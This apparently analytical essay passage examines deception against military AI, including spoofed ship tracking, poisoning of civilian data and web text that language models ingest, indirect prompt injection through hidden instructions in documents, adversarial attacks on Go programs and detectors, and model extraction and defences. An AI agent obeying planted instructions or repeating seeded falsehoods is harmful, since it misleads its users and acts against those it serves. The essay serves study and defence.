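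On the weekend of 21–22 November 2026, an Iranian supertanker called *Khat Shekan*, or "Line Breaker", appeared on some of these maps, leaving the Persian Gulf. By Monday it seemed to have passed the American naval blockade, the first such passage since July. But Bloomberg's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the ship had no permanent identification number and no earlier voyages, and that several other tracking services did not show it. Satellite images showed no such vessel, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026). At the time, President Trump was threatening to sink any Iranian ship that tried to break the blockade.

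Inventing the tanker did not require deceiving a ship's navigation receiver, as GNSS spoofing does. A real ship's crew can also broadcast a false position. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) describes how, in July 2025, the 333-metre tanker *Skipper* reported a position near Iran where a radar satellite found no ship. A few hours earlier, outside interference had made ships in the area appear to sail in circles, so an analyst had to separate two causes of false positions in the same data on the same night.

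In February 2021, nine Swedish naval vessels appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres, but the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how analysts found a telltale pattern in the technical details of the false AIS messages and searched a worldwide database for it. They found the same pattern in the tracks of nearly 100 American and European naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021.

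The analysts could check 15 of the ships against satellite images taken at the right time. None was at its suspected false position, but all were where AIS showed them when they broadcast normally. One image showed empty sea off Ireland where AIS had placed the aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* with five other warships. For most of the other vessels, no satellite had passed at the right time, so those cases remain unconfirmed.

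The false tracks matched how navies use AIS. Warships often sail with it switched off, and the tracks appeared mainly near ports and in busy waters, where a real warship would probably have switched it on. Some tracks took NATO ships into Russian waters. In June 2021 the British destroyer HMS *Defender* appeared to sail to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, while a live webcam showed the ship at the dock in Odesa. A few days later the ship did sail through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots. Global Fishing Watch argues that if the *Defender* had not been broadcasting its true position, a false track could have shown it much closer to shore and given Russia a pretext for an attack. The study did not establish who made the tracks.

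Official statistics also depend on these broadcasts. The British office UKMTO counts traffic through the Strait of Hormuz from AIS alone, so its count misses ships that switch AIS off and can include ships that don't exist. Its list for the first week of August 2026 marks the flags of five of about 40 ships as false. Schuler (2026) reported in *Fog of War Deepens in Hormuz* that by October, conflicting traffic figures were making it hard to establish what was happening in the strait.

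### Why copies do not confirm a report

Some of the first invented AIS tracks that Global Fishing Watch noticed came from simulated sailing races. The organiser had uploaded the yachts' positions to a public site that collects ship data from contributors. Such sites pass their data on to other providers, including subscription services for monitoring the sea, so an analyst who compared three services might have found the same invented track on all of them.

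The odds rule from the section on decoys shows why such agreement is weak evidence. Suppose an analyst sees a tanker on five websites, all of which would show it if it were real. If each site independently showed a nonexistent ship 10 percent of the time, all five would do so only once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 2 percent chance that someone has planted the ship in a feed that all five use, the chance of false agreement rises to about 1 in 50. The five sites together then multiply the odds that the tanker is real by about 50 rather than 100,000, and adding more sites that use the same feed would barely raise that figure.

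If the analyst first put the odds that the tanker exists at 1 to 4, the websites raise them to 12.5 to 1, or 93 percent. A radar satellite that would detect a real supertanker 99 times in 100 then passes over and finds no ship. That divides the odds by 100 and lowers the probability to 11 percent. One independent source can outweigh any number of copies, provided the analyst knows which sources are independent.

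A program can find copies of a false report by comparing their wording, but a language model can make them harder to recognise by rewriting the report in fifty different ways. Relying on the same models can also make analysts' judgements less diverse, a risk that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call "algorithmic monoculture" in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. If three headquarters ask the same model about the same photograph, their agreement counts for little more than one opinion.

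### Civilian data as a military target

In their November 2026 article, Bresnick and Probasco argue that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy, which could profoundly affect how civilians use data. An army gains by altering the information its enemy uses to make decisions, and that information now includes records that once had no military use.

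Lin (2026) testified to an American congressional commission that telecommunications metadata, logistics and health records, financial signals and the locations of consumers' phones can all acquire military significance once China's army combines them with its own intelligence. Lin was discussing China's collection of such data, but its military value would also give China's opponents a reason to corrupt it. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul found in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the Chinese army sought decision-support systems and data fusion software in procurement requests from 2023 and 2024. Defense One reports that Chinese military researchers list "data pollution" among the ways to attack an enemy's AI.

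Falsifying records to deceive an enemy would also harm civilians who use the same records. An enemy general may use a freight database to work out where ammunition is going, and a hospital may use it to check when its medicines will arrive. If an attacker alters the database to mislead the general, the hospital gets the wrong date too.

False data can also endanger civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir program that searches unstructured data for signs that civilians are near a target. If false posts claimed that everyone had left a village, such a program might undercount the people at risk. In 2024 three scholars at the AI Now Institute warned that bad data in commercial AI models would make civilians more likely to become targets, and that adversaries could easily manipulate the models (Defense One). IAPS's *AI Decision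 Support Systems* adds that such errors can lead to misidentified targets even when a human remains formally in control.

Bresnick and Probasco's argument is still largely a forecast. The false ship tracks show that people corrupt civilian data that navies also use, but they do not show that an army has altered a civilian database to mislead an enemy's AI. An attacker seldom knows which of a system's many sources affect its output, and a false record may be detected because it contradicts the others. Widely shared sources such as AIS are therefore more attractive targets, because one forgery reaches many systems at once.

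### Text written for machines to read

One Russian disinformation network published more than six million coordinated articles in a year, according to CEPA's *How to Make AI Tell the Truth*. Few people will read most of them. OODA Loop's *Information Integrity Is a National Security Must* describes a Russian effort to plant false claims in the online text that AI systems take in, so that the systems repeat those claims to users. The Israeli research institute INSS notes that users may never see the manipulated source, only an answer that draws on it.

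Seeded text can reach a model through its training data, as poisoned documents do, or through a web search the model runs while answering a question. Search is faster because an article published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon, but the article's influence ends once searches stop finding it.

CEPA's explanation that training treats frequency as credibility is too simple, because developers remove many duplicates and a model also learns from everything else written on a subject. Seeding probably works best where little else exists. Five false articles about a bridge in a small village may be all that a search finds, whereas thousands about a famous battle would appear alongside a large body of accurate text. The figure of six million measures the network's output, not its effect on military users, which could be close to zero.

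Armies plan to give public text to their models. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes Chinese military patent applications for generative AI that produces reports from open sources. One application from December 2024 proposed training a language model on open-source material along with human, signals, geospatial and technical intelligence. Anyone who planted false text in the open sources could then influence a model that also handled secret intelligence.

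A document can also contain hidden instructions for the model that reads it, an attack called indirect prompt injection. A language model receives its user's request and the document as one stream of text, and it doesn't always distinguish commands from other text. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 draft research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. The risk is greater with an AI agent because it can take actions as well as answer questions. Hidden instructions might cause it to omit a report from a summary or send a file to the wrong place.

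Unlike a false article, a hidden instruction doesn't have to be believable, because it isn't meant to persuade anyone. Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to hidden instructions because they deliberately collect documents written by their enemies. An enemy who expects an AI agent to process a captured laptop can plant instructions in its files beforehand.

### What generative AI adds to deception

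The staff behind Operation Fortitude had to invent an army group's radio traffic by hand and keep it consistent for months. A language model can write thousands of messages between imaginary units and keep track of their commanders, supply requests and timetable. It can also write soldiers' letters and local news items that fit the same story. An American counter-intelligence official told Defense One that "AI has made deception scalable" and described cloned faces, synthetic voices and whole fake identities that can fool people who know the real person well.

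In his fake radio call at Pokrovsk, Maurin only had to sound like a soldier in trouble. Voice cloning could extend this trick by imitating a particular commander. But an enemy who intercepts radio traffic can also locate its source, and will not believe for long in a brigade whose battalions all transmit from the same lorry. Even if generative AI produces the words and voices, the deceiver still has to put transmitters in the right places.

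A model can also help plan a deception. Planners need to work out what the enemy would expect to see if the false story were true, and which missing detail would give it away. They can ask a model to play the enemy analyst and look for contradictions. The quality of its answers depends on how well its training data covers that enemy, and the data probably does not include the enemy's secret methods.

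An essay in War on the Rocks suggests that military deception could be AI's "killer app", since technologies that mislead seem to be beating those meant to reveal the whole battlefield. The argument is more persuasive for messages, pictures and voices than for physical objects. Generative AI can make a photograph of a tank, but it can't put a heat source in a field for an enemy drone to detect.

### Fakes in war since 2022

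In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian television channel's website. In it, he appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head did not match the body well and the voice sounded wrong. The Ukrainian government had warned the public two weeks earlier to expect such a fake, and Zelensky answered with a genuine video the same day. There was no sign that any unit surrendered.

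A forger could make a far better video today, but this one failed only partly because of its poor quality. The surrender was also implausible, the audience had been warned, and Zelensky could reply at once through channels that Ukrainians trusted. A fake with a more plausible message did better during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when several Indian news outlets reported as genuine a deepfake of a Pakistani army spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft.

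More fakes appeared during the war with Iran. The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* counts more than 110 synthetic videos that Iran aimed at Western audiences in the spring of 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists fake images of damage to the American aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln*, videos of strikes that never happened, and satellite images of American bases altered with AI. These accounts show how much Iran produced, but give no evidence that the fakes changed a military decision. The US Navy, for example, could check directly whether its carrier was damaged.

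The altered satellite images may matter more in the long run. Analysts were able to expose the phantom tanker and the false warship tracks with satellite images because those images came from a source the forger did not control. An image that reaches an analyst through social media lacks that protection.

American commanders are also worried about fakes. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said his own staff had played tricks on him with AI, and that outsiders probably could not have told the deepfakes from real recordings. According to Defense One, he warned that doubt about what is true would weaken the country's ability to "generate that unity of effort" against an attack. He also expected AI agents to attack military data sets, and said the government was working to protect the data. In the same speech he credited closely coordinated intelligence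 with the rescue of an F-15 pilot behind enemy lines in April. Such operations would suffer most if commanders stopped trusting shared data.

### Belief and doubt

Bradley warns about doubt, whereas the makers of the Zelensky video presumably wanted people to believe it. A fake that people believe should lead them to take a particular action, such as surrendering or moving to the wrong place. If fakes spread doubt instead, people should act more slowly, make extra checks and reject true reports.

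Fakes can cast doubt on genuine videos even if analysts catch most of the fakes. Suppose analysts receive 100 genuine videos and an enemy adds 900 fakes. The analysts reject 90 percent of the fakes and keep all the genuine videos. Only 53 percent of the remaining 190 videos are real. A commander who wanted to be 90 percent sure before acting could no longer act on any single video alone. If the analysts caught 99 percent of the fakes, 92 percent of the remaining videos would be real, which would meet the commander's threshold.

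The phantom tanker fits this account better than the other. Euronews' *Tracker says Iranian tanker reported in Strait of Hormuz is fake* (2026) had reported its exposure on the Sunday, yet the false signal still "passed" the blockade by Monday. Analysts told Bloomberg that Iran might be trying to make an already difficult monitoring job harder. The evidence is weak, since nobody has proved who sent the signal and continuing it took almost no effort. Public claims of success in intelligence work can be just as hard to verify. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether a Chinese company really recorded two American B-2 stealth bombers talking to each other. The company released what it said was the recording early in the war and then deleted it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

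Krohley (2025) writes in *Anchoring Intelligence* that American military AI is only as good as its inputs. According to War on the Rocks, American military planners increasingly depend on online information, even as synthetic content makes its origin and truth uncertain. The officials who spoke to Defense One agreed, and their positions give their view some weight. But none of them described a commander rejecting a true report because he thought it was fake, which would be the clearest test of the claim that synthetic content creates doubt about real information.

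There is better evidence that people believe small, short deceptions. Maurin's radio call had to convince a few listeners for two minutes, and they acted on it. A fake posted in public has to withstand checks by thousands of people, some with satellite images or webcams. Militaries are therefore likely to get specific results from a forged message to one headquarters and general confusion from a flood of videos.

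Confusion is most useful to a side that gains when its enemy waits, such as an army hiding its preparations. It hurts a government that has to persuade allies that an attack is real. Spreading confusion can also make it harder to get an enemy to believe a particular fake. The Russian soldiers at Pokrovsk left their bunker because they trusted a voice they had intercepted, but soldiers who have heard hundreds of cloned voices may stay inside.

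## What an enemy learns by watching or capturing an autonomous system

Maurin's false radio call worked because he guessed correctly how the Russian soldiers listening would react. An enemy can also learn how an autonomous weapon reacts, by watching it in use or by taking apart one that has crashed.

Commanders want to know what a weapon will do before they launch it, and military lawyers have to judge in advance whether it will attack only lawful targets. Both want it to be predictable, but an enemy may then be able to predict it too.

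### Predictable outcomes and predictable methods

A football coach expects a penalty taker to shoot at the goal, but the goalkeeper should not know which corner the ball will go to. Similarly, a commander needs to know that a drone will attack only radars inside a given area, but has much less need to know which side of a hill it will pass. An enemy wants to know the route in order to intercept the drone.

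*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign page, objects that these weapons are designed to be unpredictable so that they stay ahead of enemy systems. The objection is strong if chance affects what a weapon attacks, but much weaker if a drone only chooses at random among routes its commander has approved. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the technology ethics institute IEET, points out that predictability comes in degrees. An army can therefore demand more predictability for targets than for routes.

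An autonomous system can follow sensible rules and still help an enemy. Matthew Corbett, writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines a reconnaissance drone that loses its radio link because of jamming. It visits preset search areas in order, then flies back to where it lost contact and continues towards its operator until it can report. The owner can explain every step, but an enemy who had watched a few flights could wait for the drone at the next area, or jam it on purpose and follow it to the operator.

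### A game with two routes

Suppose drones can reach a target by two routes, and the enemy can guard only one but stops any drone that takes it. If the planning software always picks the route it rates best, an enemy who has noticed this will guard that route and stop every drone. If the software picks between the routes at random with equal probability, the enemy will stop only about half of them, whichever route he guards. Knowing the rule doesn't help him, because he still can't predict the next choice.

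An observer can notice a fixed habit quickly. A drone that chose at random between two routes would take a particular one five times in a row only once in 32 cases, so five such flights would already make an observer suspicious.

Randomness has a price when one route is better. Suppose a drone gets through on route A 90 percent of the time if nobody guards it, but on the longer route B only 60 percent of the time. If the drone takes A with probability *p*, its chance of success is

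0.9 × *p* if the enemy guards B, and 0.6 × (1 − *p*) if he guards A.

An enemy who knows *p* guards whichever route will leave the drone with the lower chance of success. The drone therefore does best at *p* = 0.4, where its chance is the same whichever route the enemy guards.

| How the drone chooses | Success with no enemy | Success when the enemy knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 90% | 0% |
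| A half the time | 75% | 30% |
| A 40% of the time | 72% | 36% |

The best mix uses the better route less often, because the enemy has more reason to guard it. If no enemy is present, the mix wastes 18 flights in every 100. If the only possibilities are no enemy and an enemy who knows the rule, the mix is worth using when the chance of such an enemy is more than one-third.

Choosing routes at random also makes accountability harder. If a drone crashes into a house below route B, "the software drew a random number" does not adequately explain why it was there. Planners can make the random choice before launch and keep the record at base, so that investigators can later reconstruct it. Each route also has to be acceptable by itself, since flying over a school only rarely does not make any one flight safer for the pupils. Friendly air defence crews need to know which route was chosen, or they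 may shoot the drone down.

### How attackers beat superhuman Go programs

In most real problems nobody can calculate the best mix, so developers train software by trial and error and hope that it has no bad habits. The board game Go is a good test of that hope. Players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best programs play far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program. The attacking program repeatedly played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo on any position but didn't use its weights, so this was a grey-box attack.

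Their first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game by passing while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against a version that didn't look ahead, and training it took 0.13 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the repaired program and found a different weakness. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. It won 97.3 percent of games against ordinary KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game,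 often until one move before it lost the ring.

Amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. Its strategy was what game theorists call a best response, one that does as well as possible against a particular opponent. An opponent's exploitability is how much a best response gains over the result when both sides play perfectly. In the route game, a drone that always takes route A gets through 0 percent of the time instead of 36 percent, so its exploitability is 36 percentage points.

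One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack by studying records of the games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program that someone else ran online. Once anyone has found a weakness, other people may be able to exploit it without access to the software. Without further training, the attacking program won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, though human players have beaten both with the same idea.

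### Defended versions of KataGo

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two more defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One defence was nine rounds of training that alternated between an attacker and KataGo. The other was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table gives the results of ring attacks by newly trained attackers. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work.

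| Defended version | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Extra training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Extra training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences in these rows held, but the attackers differed too, so the rows don't show whether KataGo was getting better or worse. The extra training also didn't prevent a new attack, which got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The attacker using it won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps.

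The defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker beat the nine-round version 81 percent of the time at 512 steps, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But what KataGo learned in each round protected it against little more than the variant it had just seen, even though people find all the variants easy to counter.

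Jules Hurst argues in the Modern War Institute's collection that programs beat people at games because they are used in exactly the conditions they were trained in. But conditions can differ from training even when the board and rules stay the same. In Go, an opponent steered KataGo into positions that had hardly ever come up when it played against itself.

An enemy watching drones has a much harder job than these researchers. He sees a few flights instead of millions of games, often can't tell why an attack failed, and faces an opponent who can change the software at any time. But the Go program has two defensive advantages that a drone in the field lacks. Each player has a limited set of legal moves, and the program starts out far better than any human.

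Training against varied opponents may help. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) trained software for small drones that chase or escape each other. Each version trained against a mixture of opponents, because software trained only against the latest one tends to lose its ability to beat earlier ones. The software worked on real 10-centimetre drones over 42 flights, some against human pilots. However, those opponents had not carried out the kind of long, dedicated search for a weakness that led to KataGo's defeat.

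### The marines and the cardboard box

A group of American marines reportedly beat a detection system by watching what it did and then behaving differently. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had built the software to detect people as part of a programme called Squad X. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) reports that the algorithm was trained for six days before eight marines tried to touch the robot carrying it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two others approached under a cardboard box. Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* adds that some used trees.

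According to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, the system had learned to detect people walking. This plausibly explains why a somersaulting marine fooled it, since the movement differed from what it had learned (distribution shift). The marines worked out their methods within a day, without a model or any calculation.

The story is weak evidence, though. All these articles repeat one passage in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, which relies on the recollection of Phil Root, a deputy director at DARPA. They give no test report, no description of the detector and no figure for how often it detected marines who walked normally. A test of eight people on one day also can't show how the system would have performed after its developers had added somersaults to the training data. A known trick, like the ring attack in its original form,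 is probably easy to counter.

Soldiers facing such a system in war would have the same motive to experiment. An intelligent adversary has "strong incentives to change the game" (Brookings, 2020).

### What investigators found in Russian drones

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of this and other Molniyas and found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drones also contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers from the American company Nvidia that cost a few hundred dollars.

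Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted. Experts could view its stored terrain images, which could keep the drone on course, and read code that showed what kinds of target it would attack. The software had been trained to recognise propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). An operator had chosen the petrol station in advance, and the drone was supposed to find a tank there by itself, but it failed to get round a building.

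Both articles draw on the same investigation, so they don't confirm each other. The hardware is well established, because reporters photographed modules in two largely intact drones and Nvidia identified the modules from the pictures. The public has to rely on Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the code for an account of what it contains.

Ukraine published an examination of another Russian drone, the V2U, in 2025. It too carried a Jetson Orin, and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that it presumably navigated by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs. The drone had only one satellite navigation module, which suggested that Ukrainian interference had led the Russians to rely less on satellite signals.

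Accounts of the V2U's radio differ. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* describes a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card that would let a pilot fly the drone over the mobile network. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts needed for operator control. Both may be right if Russia has built several versions. A wreck is reliable evidence only about that particular drone, so an enemy who designs a countermeasure around it may find that the next batch is different.

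### What each part reveals

An examiner can learn little from a processor alone, but much more from the software and data. When Ukraine found a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile in August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) said only that the processor "may indicate" the use of AI.

| Recovered item | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | The size of model the drone could run | Whether it ran one |
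| Program code | Target categories, thresholds, rules for a lost link | How well the software works in practice |
| Reference images | The area and route the planners had in mind | The routes of other drones |
| Model weights | An exact copy of the detector | What the next version will do |

Neither article on the Molniya mentions its model's weights. But a drone that recognises targets without a radio link has to carry them on board, so anyone who recovers an undamaged, unencrypted module probably has the weights too.

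The list of targets may be the most useful item in the short term. Once a city knows drones are looking for propane tanks, it can screen the tanks from view without any mathematics. Reference images may show where to place jammers or interceptors, but images from one drone are much less useful if the planners vary the routes at random.

### From black box to white box

Without a captured model, an army that wants to test a camouflage pattern has to put it on a vehicle and wait for a drone. It may lose a vehicle in each test, and if the drone flies past, the army can't tell whether the pattern worked or the drone was looking for something else. With the model's weights, engineers can run the detector on thousands of pictures in private. They can also calculate the gradient directly, which turns a black-box problem into a white-box one.

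Extracting a model through queries is a slower way to get a copy, because the attacker has to train a second model on the recorded answers. If a linear model has 1,000 inputs and returns exact scores, the attacker can work out every weight from 1,001 well-chosen queries, because each answer supplies one equation. Deep networks take far more queries, and the copy is usually only approximate.

Extraction is harder still if the model returns only a label. A choice among ten labels carries at most 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10). A small detector with 3 million parameters of 8 bits each holds 24 million bits, so copying it exactly would take at least 7 million answers. A useful imitation needs fewer, especially if the attacker knows which public model the developers started from. But someone who only sees which vehicles a drone attacks will never collect nearly that many answers. Watching a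 system can reveal its habits, as it did to the Go expert, but it won't recover the underlying model.

Capturing a system does not guarantee a successful attack. RAND describes white-box attacks as the best case for the attacker, but its printed patches still failed when the drone flew higher. Capture also helps an enemy less if the model closely resembles a public one, since RAND's black-box attacks on a simple network did nearly as much damage as its white-box attack.

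### Encryption, erasure and new models

Encryption scrambles stored files so that nobody can read them without a key. An autonomous drone has to unscramble its own model to use it, so it must carry the key in flight. If the key is in ordinary storage next to the model, anyone who finds the model can also find the key. Crews can instead load the key just before launch into memory that is erased when the power fails. This protects the model if the battery comes loose in a crash, but not necessarily if the drone lands intact with its computer still running.

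Even the cheap Jetson Orin supports encrypted storage, so the module in Zaporizhzhia was more likely left readable through haste or indifference than because of price. Secure set-up does take time and skill, and somebody has to manage keys for thousands of disposable drones. If the storage is encrypted, an examiner can still record the captured computer's outputs without reading the weights, as long as it works and accepts pictures. Wang and colleagues used this kind of grey-box access to beat KataGo.

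A drone could also erase its model when it is lost, but it must first detect the loss. A hard landing, a long radio silence and a drained battery can all happen to a drone that isn't lost, and erasing the model by mistake in flight would leave the drone unable to find its target. A crash may also break the erasing mechanism but leave the storage chip intact.

Erasing the model from downed drones has to work almost every time, because the enemy needs only one intact copy. Suppose 200 drones come down in enemy territory without exploding, and erasure succeeds independently in 99 percent of them. The chance that all 200 models are erased is 0.99 to the 200th power, or 13 percent, so the enemy has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one. At 99.9 percent reliability, the enemy's chance is still 18 percent.

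A military that expects the enemy to capture a copy of its model can replace the model often, so that the captured copy is soon out of date. If enemy engineers need three weeks to design and paint a pattern that fools the captured model, and the drones get a new model every two weeks, the pattern will be ready only after the model it targets has been replaced. This works only if the new model has different weaknesses. A model retrained on the same pictures may keep the old weaknesses, and an attack designed against the old version may then still work.

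The Go experiments suggest that a bigger change delays attackers but does not stop them. When Tseng and colleagues switched to a vision transformer, the original attacker's win rate fell to 2.5 percent at 512 search steps. After further training, the attacker won 78 percent of games against much deeper search. A drone maker that frequently changed the type of network would also need chips that can run each one and a way to update drones already in crates near the front. Each new model needs testing as well, and an army that replaces its model every two weeks has less than two weeks to find the new one's faults.

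## Defending military AI against deception

Replacing a drone's model often makes a captured copy of the old one less useful to the enemy, but the new model may be just as easy to fool. Developers can also make the model more robust, add checks around it or have a person review its output. An enemy who knows about a defence can usually look for a way round it, so its value depends on how much harder it makes the enemy's task. A defence also has drawbacks for the defender, even when nobody is attacking.

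### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the attacker's own method while the model is still learning. The training program alters each image to make the current model fail, then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. In the earlier notation, with θ for the model's parameters, it looks for

min over θ of E[ max over δ of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ], where no number in δ is larger than ε

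The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change δ that most damages the model's answer. The outer minimum is the training, which reduces the average loss E over all the altered images. No program can find the true maximum, so the attack approximates it by taking several small steps along the gradient. Ten steps make training about 11 times slower, because each step needs its own gradient calculation and updating the model needs one more.

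RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests the resulting models with a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's entries with ordinary models on photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of tiny images, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Collection | Largest change to a pixel | Most robust model, normal images | Same model under attack | Best ordinary model, normal images |
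|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3% of the brightness range | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 1.6% of the brightness range | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Ordinary models get almost every image wrong under such attacks, so the gain is large. But the attacks still fool the robust models on about one in five of the images they would otherwise get right. Robust models are also less accurate on normal images. Differences in design explain part of the gap to the best ordinary model, but Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models scored 8.5 points lower on average than ordinary models of the same design. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

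A perfect score against altered images may be impossible, because some attacks in effect change what the picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people also misread many of the altered CIFAR-10 images that defeated the best model of the time.

These tests make small changes to every pixel, whereas a patch makes large changes to a few. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a person detector against both at once. It scored 60 and 56 out of 100 against two kinds of adversarial clothing, in one case 29.7 points higher than the best earlier defence. Training on patches alone gave little protection against the clothing. Doubling the patch size made the detector much less robust, perhaps because large patches hide too much of the person for it to learn anything.

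The National Academies warned that defences trained on known attacks do not work against new ones. They added that too much adversarial training might let an enemy who can query the model work out which attacks its developers had prepared for.

### Training with few images

Armies often lack the data for adversarial training. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried to protect a detector that finds cars in overhead images, using only 780 training images. They report that adversarial training was very unstable in this setting and gave poor results. Instead, they put patches of random noise on the cars and blacked out the background, so that the detector had to learn from the cars themselves. In a final stage, they added the original images back to prevent widespread false detections in ordinary backgrounds.

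The table gives the detector's average confidence in the cars. The usual threshold for reporting one is 0.5.

| Test | Ordinary training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital patch calculated on the same detector | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed patch calculated on an undefended detector | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Motion blur, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Motion blur, printed patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

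On average, the method turned missed cars into detected ones in tests with printed patches on real car roofs. However, the attacker who designed those patches didn't know about the defence. In digital tests with an attacker who did, changing the patch's starting pattern lowered the average score from 0.62 to 0.48, just below the detection threshold. The defence also made the detector much worse at finding blurred cars without patches, which is a serious drawback on a shaking drone.

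### Certified robustness

A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certified robustness provides a mathematical proof that changing a particular input within a stated limit cannot alter the model's output.

A common method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most frequent answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies gives that answer, no change shorter than

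*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations, such as 2.33 for 99 percent. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.58. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values from 0 to 1, which has a length of √3, or about 1.7. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover even one repainted pixel, and a camouflage net changes thousands.

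Smoothing is also slow, because the model may have to run thousands of times per image to estimate *p*. At 30 frames a second, even 1,000 runs per frame would mean 30,000 a second on a drone's small computer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a smoothed detector's average confidence was only 0.46 for cars with a patch of plain random noise.

Other methods make many copies of the picture and cover a different part of each, so that at least one copy is free of the patch. Wang and colleagues note that these defences fail against large patches or several at once. A proof also needs an exact description of every change it covers, and nobody has one for mud, a sagging net or a cage welded to a turret. Where a proof does apply, it guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same, even if the model has already mistaken a tank for a tractor.

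### Removing patches and declining to decide

Software can also look for suspicious areas in an image and blank or smooth them before the image reaches the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested such defences on 540 frames of a printed patch, filmed with a phone. Two defences, LGS and NAPGuard, removed the patch effectively. A third, PAD, tended to mistake people for patches, which caused the detector to make errors. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on.

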